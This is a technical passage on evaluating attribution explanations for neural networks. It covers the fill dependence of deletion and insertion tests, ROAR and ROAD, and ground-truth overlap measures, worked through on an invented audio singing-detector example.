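### Circularity

The linear model with weights (2, 1) and input (1, 3) shows why a shared fill matters. Feature 2 ranks first with a baseline of (0, 0), but feature 1 ranks first with a baseline of (0, 2.5). The table lists the scores for both rankings under both fills.

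| Fill in the test | Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Feature 2 first | 5, 2, 0 | **2.25** | **2.75** |
| (0, 0) | Feature 1 first | 5, 3, 0 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| (0, 2.5) | Feature 2 first | 5, 4.5, 2.5 | 4.125 | 3.375 |
| (0, 2.5) | Feature 1 first | 5, 3, 2.5 | **3.375** | **4.125** |

Each ranking scores better than the other when the test uses that ranking's baseline as the fill. Removing a feature lowers the output by exactly the attribution it gets when the test's fill is the baseline, so the best deletion order starts with the largest of these attributions. Both explanations describe the model correctly, so the test can only detect which one used the same fill.

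When contributions are additive, the insertion score adds no information to the deletion score for a given fill. The areas under the two curves always sum to $f(x)+f(b)$, which is 5 for the first fill and 7.5 for the second, so a ranking that does well on one score does equally well on the other.

Deep networks show the same effect, though less strongly. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, computed Shapley values for photographs with four fills: the dataset's average colour, patches from random training images, colours from the same photograph, and inpainting from neighbouring pixels. They tested each set of values with all four fills, using deletion and a combination of deletion and insertion. In six of the eight comparisons, the values computed with the same fill as the test scored best. In the other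 two they came second, by less than 0.002.

Blücher and colleagues find it reassuring that fill mismatches did not change which type of method scored best. In the inpainting test, Shapley values scored 0.47 on the combined measure with a matching fill and 0.40 with the worst alternative, while the best other method scored 0.35. This supports using the scores to compare very different methods, but not to choose between two fills for the same method, because a mismatch alone can change the score by 0.07.

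García-Peguinho and colleagues did not compute faithfulness scores for audio because of this circularity. Their caution seems justified, since in one audio comparison, ranking the methods by a faithfulness score gave the opposite order from ranking them by ground truth.

### Rankings with eleven fills

*Back to the Baseline* tested the dependence on the fill at a larger scale. The researchers ranked more than 15 attribution methods by their deletion scores on a ResNet50, using over 2,000 photographs, and repeated the ranking with different fills. They used 11 fills in total:

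- single colours: zero, the dataset's mean or median, the photograph's own mean, or a random colour
- uniform or Gaussian noise
- the photograph's pixels, shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
- the photograph with its frequency components scrambled, in either strength or phase

Deletion's ranking of methods changed greatly with the fill. A method could rank near the top with one fill and near the bottom with another, so anyone promoting a method could choose a fill that favored it. Deletion was just as unreliable on a vision transformer, in a test with nine fills and 6,000 explanations.

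Insertion gave much more stable rankings than deletion on the ResNet50, over 14,000 explanations and all 11 fills. On the vision transformer, it was somewhat less stable. This stability is surprising because, in an additive model, insertion depends on the fill exactly as much as deletion does.

The researchers attribute it to out-of-distribution images. They measured how unusual each image was by comparing the network's internal representation of it with the closest one from the training data. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were out-of-distribution by this measure. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data.

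The reason is that insertion starts with an image made entirely of fill. Methods do well if the first pieces they restore quickly make the image recognisable to the network, and those pieces may be much the same for every fill. The ranking would then be stable across fills, but it would mostly reflect how the network responds to strange images. The study shows that stable rankings and strange images occur together, but it does not isolate the cause. The evidence for this explanation would be stronger if the stability disappeared when insertion started from a realistic image.

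*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) recommended deletion over insertion because deletion starts near the real input. It also found that deletion favours maps that sharply mark a few important regions, while insertion favours more diffuse maps, which also restore secondary evidence early. The two scores can therefore rank two maps differently even if neither map describes the model better.

### Two propositions about linear models

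*Back to the Baseline* also argues mathematically that changing the fill changes which method is optimal, even for a linear model. Its first proposition is that, with a fill of zero, occlusion, RISE, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input all achieve the lowest possible deletion score. This is correct if the methods also use zero as their baseline, because they then all rank features by $w_ix_i$.

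In the second proposition, the test adds a random number between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of replacing it. The paper concludes that the best methods with this fill are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. In a linear model, both return the weights themselves, so the test changes the feature with the largest weight first.

The sign is wrong here. The noise is never negative and averages ½, so "removing" feature $i$ changes the output by $+\tfrac12w_i$ on average. If $u_i$ is the $i$-th feature in the removal order and $d$ is the number of features, the paper's deletion score, which sums the outputs after each removal, has the average

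$$d\,f(x)+\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}(d-i+1)\,w_{u_i}$$

Features removed early have the largest multipliers, so the sum is smallest when the features with the smallest weights are removed first. This is the reverse of the gradient's order, which makes the gradient's ranking the worst possible one for this test. In the example with weights (2, 1), removing feature 1 first gives average outputs of 5, 6 and 6.5 and an area of 5.875. Removing feature 2 first gives 5, 5.5 and 6.5 and a better area of 5.625.

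The proof for zero fill drops a minus sign and then applies an inequality in the wrong direction, so the two errors cancel. The proof for noise fill has no minus sign to drop, so only the second error remains. The proposition would hold if the noise were always negative. If the noise averaged zero, all rankings would tie, because a linear model's average output would never change.

The proposition also describes a different fill from the one in the experiments, which replace pixels with uniform noise. With this noise fill, the average drop for feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i-\tfrac12)$, so the best ranking uses a baseline of ½. Despite these corrections, the paper is right in its general claim that the optimal ranking for a linear model depends on the fill.

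### Removing information without making strange images

According to *Back to the Baseline*, a good fill should remove the information in a region and still leave an image that resembles the training data. The researchers measured removal by how far the network's raw class scores fell as the fill covered more of the image. No existing fill did well on both criteria, and those that lowered the class scores most also produced the strangest images.

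Generative fills look realistic but can put back the evidence that the mask removed. In the paper's example, one explanation selected scattered random pixels and another selected a coherent region. The generator reconstructed much the same scene in both cases, so the deletion scores were identical and of little use for distinguishing the random pixels from the structured explanation.

Blücher and colleagues are more favourable to generative fills. They found that a vision transformer's outputs and internal representations were much the same whether they inpainted the removed patches of a photograph or omitted those patches' tokens. They measure a fill's reliability by how much of the original class's probability remains after random removal. But that probability can stay high either because the image looks natural or because the generator has restored the removed evidence.

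The alternative in *Back to the Baseline* is a fixed image for each network, chosen to produce no activity in the layer just before the output. The search describes an image by the strengths $r$ and phases $\varphi$ of its frequency components, where the phases determine how the components line up. It fixes the strengths at their averages over the dataset and adjusts only the phases:

$$\varphi^*=\arg\min_\varphi\left\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal F^{-1}(re^{i\varphi})\big)\right\rVert^2$$

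$\mathcal F^{-1}$ turns the frequency components back into an image, and $f_\ell$ is the network up to its second-to-last layer. If the search brings the output of $f_\ell$ to zero, only the final layer's biases determine the class scores. Fixing the strengths of the frequency components makes the image look more like a photograph.

This fill balanced removal and realism better than the others. Part of that advantage is built in, because the search reduces the same internal activity that is used to measure strangeness. According to the paper, zero activity limits how far the image can be from the nearest training example. The search may also miss the best solution. It produced a very different image for each of nine networks, so comparisons between networks would use different fills.

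Even a perfect version of the method would not remove the circularity, because in a linear model the best explanation would still be the one that used this same image as its baseline. But the method does give a reason for choosing that image that doesn't depend on the explanation being tested.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues tried to make the altered test images resemble the images the network was trained on. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. A better explanation should lead to a larger loss of accuracy, because the pixels it ranks highest contain more of the useful information.

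One of their results shows how much retraining matters. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a retrained network reached 63.53%. Most of the information remained in the images, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

Hooker and colleagues also checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone.

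On photographs, gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse. Two methods that use the squares or the variance of gradients across noisy copies of the image did much better. The full study required training five networks on each of 540 modified datasets.

The main objection to ROAR is that it evaluates a different network from the one that produced the explanation. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were probably informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, they can't be sure the explanation was wrong, because the new network may have learned to use a redundant feature. Suppose a singer holds a note for a whole clip and the original detector uses only the first half. An explanation that marks the first half is correct, but removing that half would barely affect a retrained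 detector, which could use the second. ROAR thus reveals more about the information in the data than about how a particular network uses it.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a further problem: attributions that contain less information about the network's decisions can get better ROAR scores.

### Information in the shape of the mask

Retraining also allows the new network to learn from the blanked-out regions. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explanation marks the object, so the test blanks out the left side in one class and the right side in the other. The new network can then give the correct answer from the position of the blank alone, so its accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets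 a bad score.

The same could happen with a singing detector. If the explanations usually mark vocal frequencies in sung clips and low drums in instrumental ones, the vertical position of the gap in the spectrogram reveals the class.

Rong and colleagues express the leak with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after filling:

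$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(M;C)-I(M;C\mid x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third is the information the mask would still add once the filled image is known. If the gaps are easy to see, the third term is zero and the mask's information counts in full.

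To measure the leak, the researchers trained a network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from the masks alone, without pixel values. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one explanation method, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

The proposed remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the gaps harder to see. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving 1/6 to each direct neighbour and 1/12 to each diagonal one. If some neighbours are missing too, the software solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise.

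| Rankings compared | Rank correlation with a constant fill | Rank correlation with the new fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first vs least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first vs least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With vs without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With vs without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

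ROAD omits retraining because it no longer made much difference. In the researchers' timings, evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

These correlations show that different versions of the test agree when they use the same fill, but not that the resulting ranking is correct or that another inconspicuous fill would give the same one. The averaging, like inpainting, can also restore some of the removed content. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* found that, across a wider range of models and datasets, ROAD was no more consistent than simple alternatives.

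### Combining deletion and insertion

Blücher and colleagues looked for a score that stays stable across fills. They compared six attribution methods and a random ranking in 40 set-ups, combining five fills, four segment sizes and two versions of ResNet50. Removing the most important segments first produced 17 different rankings of the methods, and removing the least important first produced 23.

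Part of the disagreement comes from how much each score can improve on a random ranking. Let $R$ be the area under the curve for a random ranking, with outputs between 0 and 1. The deletion area can't be less than 0, so a method can beat the random ranking by at most $R$. The insertion area can't exceed 1, so the largest possible gain is $1-R$. A fill that quickly destroys the prediction might give an $R$ of 0.1, which leaves deletion very little room to separate good methods from bad ones and insertion plenty. A fill that degrades the prediction slowly has the opposite effect. Of the design choices that Blücher and colleagues varied, the fill had the largest effect on $R$.

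They therefore subtract one area from the other, using the same fill for both:

$$\text{SRG}=A_{\text{insertion}}-A_{\text{deletion}}$$

With symmetric relevance gain (SRG), a random ranking scores zero on average, and $R$ cancels out. The 40 set-ups produced only seven rankings with SRG, and these differed mainly among the weaker methods. For one method, the variance of the score across set-ups fell from 0.011 with deletion to 0.0005 with SRG.

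*Back to the Baseline* repeated the test with 12 methods and 10 fills on a single ResNet50, and found SRG as unstable as its two components. The researchers suggest that the results differ because the earlier study lacked fills that remove a lot of information. This is probably not the full explanation, because one of the earlier study's fills, patches from random training images, made the network's confidence fall steeply. The number of methods may also matter, since 12 methods can be ranked in far more ways than six.

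The linear example shows why SRG can't entirely remove the dependence on the fill. With a fill of (0, 0), the ranking that starts with feature 2 scores 0.5 and the other scores −0.5. With a fill of (0, 2.5), they score −0.75 and 0.75, respectively. Subtracting the areas corrects for how quickly a fill destroys the prediction, but the ranking whose baseline matches the fill still scores higher.

Faithfulness scores are reasonable evidence for a method if it outscores others with many fills, including ones it did not use itself. To show that silence gives better explanations than noise, or the reverse, researchers need to test both on segments whose influence they know independently.

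## How overlap with the true segments is measured

Once researchers know which segments influenced a model's output, they can check whether an explanation scores those segments highest. They use several measures of this overlap, which can disagree about which of two explanations is better. A single invented case illustrates all of them. Researchers splice a voice into segments 2, 4 and 7 of an instrumental clip, the detector reports singing, and an explanation returns these scores:

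| Segment | 0 | 1 | **2** | 3 | **4** | 5 | 6 | **7** | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.05 | 0.10 | **0.30** | 0.20 | **0.15** | 0 | 0.05 | **0.10** | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The scores add up to 1. The top three segments are 2, 3 and 4, which include two of the three true segments. The explanation wrongly ranks segment 3 second and gives segment 7 the same score as segment 1, which is instrumental.

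### Measures that use only the top segments

Let $G$ be the set of true segments, $m$ their number, and $n$ the number of segments in the clip. $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ segments with the highest scores. The simplest measure counts the segments that the two sets have in common:

$$h_k=|T_k\cap G|$$

Here $h_3=2$. Mishra and colleagues use this count for the singing detector and ignore the order within the top three.

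Dividing the count gives precision and recall:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{h_k}{k},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{h_k}{m}$$

Precision is the share of the selected segments that are true, and recall is the share of the true segments that the explanation selects. Both are 2/3 in the example, because $k$ and $m$ are both 3. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, always set $k=m$ and call the shared value, $h_m/m$, relevance rank accuracy. They designed it for questions about computer-generated pictures of simple objects. For example, if the question asks for the colour of a particular sphere, the true region is that sphere's pixels.

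Intersection over union (IoU) divides the overlap by everything that belongs to either set:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|T_k\cap G|}{|T_k\cup G|}=\frac{h_k}{k+m-h_k}$$

The example gives 2/4, or 0.5. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022) applies IoU to heart recordings, selecting as many data points as the abnormal beats contain. When $k=m$, IoU and rank accuracy put the explanations of a single clip in the same order and differ only in scale. With three true segments, finding 0, 1, 2 or 3 of them gives an IoU of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.

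The pointing game uses only the highest score. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) count a hit if the highest point of an attention map lies on the target object and a miss if it doesn't. Accuracy is the number of hits divided by the number of attempts. The example is a hit because segment 2 has the highest score. In *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Tjoa and Guan (2020) call this measure "extremely loose" because a single pixel decides the result, even if the rest of the map is wrong.

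### Measures that use all the scores

Relevance mass accuracy, also from Arras and colleagues, is the share of the total score that falls on the true segments:

$$\text{mass}=\frac{\sum_{i\in G}a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i}$$

As before, $a_i$ is the score of segment $i$. The example gives 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.55.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) comes from the evaluation of classifiers. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) applies it to explanations by treating the true region as the correct labels and the scores as predictions. The curve plots recall against the share of false segments selected as the threshold for selection falls. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen true segment has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half:

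$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{m(n-m)}\sum_{i\in G}\sum_{j\notin G}\Big(\mathbb 1[a_i>a_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb 1[a_i=a_j]\Big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb 1$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. With three true and seven false segments, there are 21 pairs:

- Segment 2 beats all seven false segments.
- Segment 4 beats six and loses to segment 3.
- Segment 7 beats five, ties with segment 1 and loses to segment 3, which makes 5.5.

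The total is 18.5 out of 21, or 0.88.

Relative contribution quantification (RCQ) comes from research on partly faked speech. *How Do Neural Spoofing Countermeasures Detect Partially Spoofed Audio?* (2024) introduced it with frames of 20 milliseconds, pooled over the whole test set. RCQ compares the average score of one category of audio, $S_c$, with the average score of all the audio, $S_{\text{all}}$:

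$$\text{RCQ}_c=100\times\frac{S_c-S_{\text{all}}}{S_{\text{all}}}$$

In the example, the true segments average 0.183 and all segments average 0.1, so the RCQ of the true segments is +83%. The false segments average 0.064, and their RCQ is −36%. RCQ also works with more than two categories. *WeDefense* (2026), a toolkit for detecting fake audio, reports it for five kinds of speech segment.

### Chance levels

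Assigning the same ten scores to segments at random would still produce some overlap with the true segments. The table gives the average overlap from such random assignments.

| Measure | Example | Chance | Chance in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common segments in the top three | 2 | 0.9 | $km/n$ |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.30 | $m/n$ |
| Recall | 0.67 | 0.30 | $k/n$ |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 0.67 | 0.30 | $m/n$ |
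| IoU | 0.50 | 0.20 | No simple formula |
| Pointing game | Hit | 0.30 | $m/n$ |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.55 | 0.30 | $m/n$ |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RCQ of the true segments | +83% | 0% | 0% |

There are 120 ways to choose three segments from ten. One of them (0.8%) matches all three true segments, and 21 match exactly two. A random choice therefore includes at least two true segments 18% of the time, so matching two of the three is weak evidence for an explanation of a single clip.

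The measures that use all the scores are more demanding here. Of the 120 possible sets of true segments, only seven would give these scores a mass of at least 0.55, and only five an AUC of at least 0.88. These counts assume that any three segments could be true. If the true segments are always consecutive, a fairer test compares their real position with the other positions they could have had.

The relevance mass expected by chance equals the share of the input that is marked true, so a mass of 0.55 is good if that share is 30% and poor if it is 60%. RCQ corrects for this by dividing a clip's mass by the share, subtracting one, and expressing the result as a percentage. With a mass of 0.55 and a share of 30%, RCQ is 0.55/0.3 − 1, or 83%. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) makes a similar correction by dividing the average positive score outside a marked box by the average inside it. In the same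 example, that ratio would be 0.35, and the chance level is 1.

RCQ's highest possible value still depends on the true segments' share of the clip. If all the score falls on those segments, RCQ is 233% when their share is 30% and 11% when it is 90%.

The share can sometimes be worked out from published results. Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?*, report relevance masses between 0.40 and 0.45 for four methods on partly synthetic speech, without giving the synthetic share. They also report RCQ for the synthetic and the genuine parts, after dividing each method's values by the larger of the two. If $p$ is the share of one category and the two categories make up all the audio, their RCQs must balance:

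$$p\,\text{RCQ}_{\text{synthetic}}+(1-p)\,\text{RCQ}_{\text{genuine}}=0$$

For all four methods, the value for the genuine parts is about −0.70 times the value for the synthetic parts, which implies a synthetic share of 0.70/1.70, or about 41%. If the average share per clip is similar to this pooled share, the masses are close to chance. The rescaled RCQs don't show this, because a value of 1 indicates only which category scored higher on average, not by how much.

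Beating chance may also be too easy a test. Zhang and colleagues found that always pointing at the centre of the picture scored 69.5% in the pointing game on one collection of photographs, because photographers tend to put large objects there. On a collection with smaller and more numerous objects, it scored 27.7%. For audio, a comparable baseline would be to select the loudest segments without using the model.

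### Thresholds and tolerances

Precision, recall and IoU require a rule for selecting segments. Some studies select every segment that scores above a threshold instead of fixing $k$. The next table applies five thresholds to the example.

| Threshold | Selected segments | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.18 | 2, 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.12 | 2, 3, 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
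| 0.08 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.04 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

The intersection over union (IoU) for the same explanation ranges from 0.25 to 0.60. Zhang and colleagues drew boxes around objects by thresholding each map at a multiple of its average score. They tuned the multiple separately for each method on held-out images, and the best values ranged from 0 to 5. Using the same multiple for every method would have favoured some methods over others.

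A tolerance around the true region has a similar effect. In the pointing game, Zhang and colleagues extended each object by 15 pixels to be fair to methods that produce coarse maps. If we extend each true segment in the example by one segment on each side, segments 1 to 8 all count as hits, and the hit rate expected by chance rises from 30% to 80%.

AUC and relevance mass need no threshold, but mass is sensitive to extreme scores. If segment 3 scored 2.0 instead of 0.20, mass would fall from 0.55 to 0.20, while AUC would fall only from 0.88 to 0.83 and the top three would still contain two true segments. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) rejected the mass measure because, on a ResNet-50, a few pixels with extreme scores dominated the sum and made plain gradients rank first. It instead counted how many of the top-scoring pixels lay inside the object's box, and used only images in which the box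 covered less than a third of the picture.

### Negative scores

Scores can also be negative. Suppose segment 5 contains a guitar solo that lowers the detector's output, and its score is −0.40 instead of 0. The result then depends on how the software handles the sign.

| Treatment of scores | Relevance mass | Highest segment | Common in top three | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the signs | 0.92 | 2 (hit) | 2 | 0.88 |
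| Set negative scores to zero | 0.55 | 2 (hit) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Take absolute values | 0.39 | 5 (miss) | 1 | 0.74 |
| Square the scores | 0.36 | 5 (miss) | 1 | 0.74 |

Keeping the signs of the scores can make the mass meaningless as a share, because negative scores shrink the total. For example, a score of −0.50 for segment 5 would give a mass of 1.10, which is more than 100%.

Published studies handle negative scores differently. Grinberg and colleagues set negative Shapley scores to zero. *Playing the network backward* (2026) takes absolute values for the pointing game, whereas *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) takes them only for one measure of stability. Mishra and colleagues listed the largest weights of either sign when they compared fills with each other, but only the largest positive weights when they compared explanations with ground truth.

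The right choice depends on what the true segments represent. If they are the segments with a voice, only positive scores should count, because an instrumental segment can correctly receive a negative score. If they include everything that influenced the output in either direction, absolute values make sense, but then the true segments should also include the guitar solo. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) also measures the sign itself, by dividing the sum of the positive scores inside the true region by the sum of all absolute scores there.

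Squaring changes relevance mass even when no score is negative. In the original example, it raises the mass from 0.55 to 0.69 because the largest score belongs to a true segment, but it leaves the ranking and AUC unchanged. Arras and colleagues had to combine scores for three colour channels into one positive score per pixel, and they tried ten ways. They reported the best result for each method and measure, and for mass the best option usually involved squares. Their figures therefore show what each method can achieve after tuning that a user without ground truth could not do.

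### Segment length

Shorter segments make an exact match harder. If we cut each of the ten segments in half, the clip has 20 segments, six of them true. A random list of six matches all of them once in 38,760 attempts, instead of once in 120. The chance of finding at least two thirds of the true segments falls from 18% to 3.7%. Counts from studies with different segment lengths are therefore not comparable, even if the same share of the audio is true. The chance levels of relevance mass and AUC stay the same, although shorter segments may make the scores noisier.

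Events in real recordings rarely start and end at segment boundaries. Bolaños and colleagues mark a 100-millisecond segment as true if it overlaps the event by more than 90 milliseconds, and as false if it doesn't overlap the event at all. They leave out all other segments when they calculate AUC. For an event that lasts from 0.33 to 0.64 seconds, only the segments starting at 0.4 and 0.5 seconds count as true, and the two at the edges are left out. This rule avoids penalising an explanation for an ambiguous segment, but it can't test whether the explanation finds the exact start of an event. An event of 90 milliseconds or less produces no true segments.

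### Ground truth wider than the evidence

An annotation marks where an event is, but the model may need only part of the event. Suppose the voice now fills segments 2, 3 and 4, and the detector responds only to the start of the phrase in segment 2. A correct explanation gives segment 2 a score of 1 and all other segments 0. This explanation gets the maximum score on both the pointing game and relevance mass. But the other two true segments tie with the seven false ones, so AUC is only 0.67. With a threshold above zero, IoU is 0.33.

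Arras and colleagues criticise IoU for favouring explanations that cover the whole object, and argue that their own two measures, relevance mass and rank accuracy, do not. This is true of relevance mass but only partly true of rank accuracy, which reaches 1 only if every true pixel outranks every other pixel. IoU with $k=m$ has the same requirement for a perfect score. In the example, rank accuracy averages 0.48 if the software breaks ties at random.

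Bolaños and colleagues had this problem with drum sounds, which have most of their energy at the start. Shortening the marked regions raised the methods' AUC but did not change their ranking, so wide annotations may do little harm when comparing methods. This would not hold if one method tended to highlight whole events and another only their beginnings.

The marked region can also miss the evidence a detector uses. In partly faked speech, researchers may mark the synthetic stretches as the true segments, but a detector can respond to the joins between synthetic and genuine speech. Both the original RCQ study and *WeDefense* found the highest RCQ in the parts with joins. An explanation that correctly highlighted the genuine side of a join would score lower on relevance mass.

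A low score can therefore result from a poor explanation or from a model that uses unexpected evidence. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, calls this uncertainty the "blame problem". *Analyzing Classifiers* interprets its ratio of outside to inside scores as a measure of how much the classifier relies on context. That interpretation assumes that the explanations are right, while a test of explanations assumes that the model uses the marked region, so the same ratio can't establish both the quality of the explanations and the model's reliance on context.

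A high score also doesn't show that an explanation reflects the model. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) points out that a method can score well by always emphasising the foreground object, whatever the model does. When the true segments contain singing, a separate voice detector could score almost perfectly as an "explanation" of a model that actually responds to the drums.

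### Averaging over clips

Averaging over many clips reduces the effect of chance. The number of true segments in a random top three has a standard deviation of 0.7 for one clip, but the average over 50 clips has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the explanations averaged 1.2 true segments over 50 clips, compared with 0.9 by chance, that would be fairly strong evidence that they contain some information.

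AUC can differ depending on whether it is calculated for each clip and then averaged, or calculated once over the pooled segments of all clips. Suppose clip A has a true segment with a score of 0.9 and a false one with 0.5, while clip B has a true segment with 0.3 and a false one with 0.1. The true segment scores higher than the false one in each clip, so the average AUC is 1. If we pool the four segments first, clip B's true segment scores below clip A's false one, and AUC is 0.75. Bolaños and colleagues average over clips. RCQ pools all frames, so long clips and clips with high scores have more influence. To limit the influence of high scores, Grinberg and colleagues first rescale each clip's scores to run from 0 to 1.

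The choice of average can also change which method ranks higher. Suppose four clips have three true segments each, and one method finds 3, 3, 0 and 0 of them while another finds 2, 2, 2 and 1. The second method finds more on average (1.75 compared with 1.5), but the first has the higher average IoU (0.50 compared with 0.43) and is the only one with any perfect matches.

The choice of clips also affects the average. Researchers usually score only clips that the model classified correctly, because a wrong answer may be based on something outside the marked region. Arras and colleagues found that relevance mass rose further when they kept only questions that the model answered very confidently or that concerned large objects. For plain gradients, the average rose from 0.49 on all correctly answered questions to 0.82 on those about large objects. Researchers must also exclude clips that contain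 singing throughout, because every explanation would get a mass of 1, and AUC is undefined without any false segments.

### When measures disagree

Two more invented explanations of the original clip, whose true segments are 2, 4 and 7, show how much the measures can differ. Explanation A gives 0.65 to segment 2, nothing to segments 4 and 7, and 0.05 to each false segment. Explanation B gives 0.17 to each true segment and 0.07 to each false one.

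| Measure | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Hit | Hit |
| Relevance mass | **0.65** | 0.51 |
| RCQ of the true segments | **+117%** | +70% |
| Common segments in the top three | 1 | **3** |
| AUC | 0.33 | **1.00** |

A does better on relevance mass and RCQ because it concentrates its score on one true segment. B does better on the number of common segments and AUC because it ranks all three true segments above the rest. A would be closer to the truth if the detector responded almost entirely to segment 2, and B would be closer if the detector used all three equally.

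The ranking of real methods can also depend on the measure. Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of their own method on the same network. The version that subtracts evidence for other classes scored higher in the pointing game (85.1% against 79.3%) but was much worse at drawing boxes around objects (an error rate of 57.0% against 38.7%). It usually marked only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough for pointing but not for finding the edges.

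The choice of measure should therefore follow from the question:

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Does the explanation lead a user to at least one true segment? | Pointing game |
| Does it find all the planted parts? | Common segments or recall, with $k=m$ |
| How much of the credit goes to the true segments? | Relevance mass with the true share, or RCQ |
| Does it rank true segments above false ones, in clips with different true shares? | AUC |
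| Does it recover the start and end of an event? | IoU, with short segments |

When researchers test two fills on the same clips and segments, the chance levels are equal and even raw relevance masses are comparable. But a fill can still change how widely the scores spread without changing their order, which affects mass but not AUC or the top three. The count of common segments and AUC are therefore safer measures of whether silence or noise identifies the right segments more often.

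## Audio spliced or altered so that the influential part is known

Researchers can create ground truth by inserting a sound at chosen places in a recording that lacks it. They then check whether an explanation ranks those places highest. The model may not rely on the inserted sound, so most of the work is ruling out other reasons for the model's answer.

### How to plant a part

Each of the following steps prevents an error that would make the test misleading.

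1. Choose sources that contain only what their labels say. If a backing singer is faintly audible on an "instrumental" track, an explanation that highlights that singer is right but counts as wrong. Zhang, Li and Du (2026), in *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence*, had two listeners check all 192 of the sounds from which they built their test mixtures.
2. Choose the position at random and record it. Otherwise, a method that always highlights the middle of a clip could score well.
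3. Match the loudness of the planted part to its surroundings. If the planted part is always the loudest, anyone can find it without looking at the model.
4. Make the joins inaudible, or measure their effect separately. Otherwise, the model may respond to the cut and not to the planted sound.
5. Keep only clips that the model classifies correctly. If a detector overlooks the planted voice, an explanation that also leaves it out may be accurate but would count as wrong.
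6. Take the planted part out again and confirm that the output changes. A model can give the right answer because of something else in the clip.

Joins between recordings can cause detectors of fake speech to raise false alarms. Su, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Anchors and Editing Sensitivity in Partial Speech Spoofing*, spliced 400 milliseconds of genuine speech into other genuine recordings of the same speaker. The spliced recordings contained no synthetic speech, but a detector's false-alarm rate rose from 2.89% to 25.63%.

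A detector may rely on the joins even when they have been smoothed. *How Do Neural Spoofing Countermeasures Detect Partially Spoofed Audio?* used recordings in which the genuine and synthetic parts overlap briefly to soften the transition. In a detector trained on such recordings, the joins still had the highest attribution for the "fake" output, with an RCQ of +25%, while the synthetic speech had −1%. A detector trained only on wholly genuine and wholly fake recordings had +22% for the joins and +26% for the synthetic speech. *Localizing Speech Deepfakes Beyond Transitions via Segment-Aware Learning* (Mao, Huang and Qian, 2026) reports a common error that fits this pattern, in which a detector identifies the transition into a fake passage but classifies the middle of the passage as genuine.

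A control splice can separate the effect of the cuts from that of the planted sound. To test a singing detector, researchers could replace three tenths of an instrumental clip with instrumental music from elsewhere in the same song, using the same cuts. If the detector's output rises about as much as it does for a spliced voice, the detector is responding to the cuts.

### Confirming that the part matters

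Zhang, Li and Du show that a correct answer doesn't prove a model used the relevant sound. They mixed two or three short sounds, such as a door creaking and footsteps, and asked eight audio-language models whether a particular sound was present. They then deleted each sound in turn and asked again. Across 18,911 correct answers, deleting the sound in question failed to lower the model's preference for "yes" over "no" in 3.6% of cases, and the model still answered "yes" in 27.3%.

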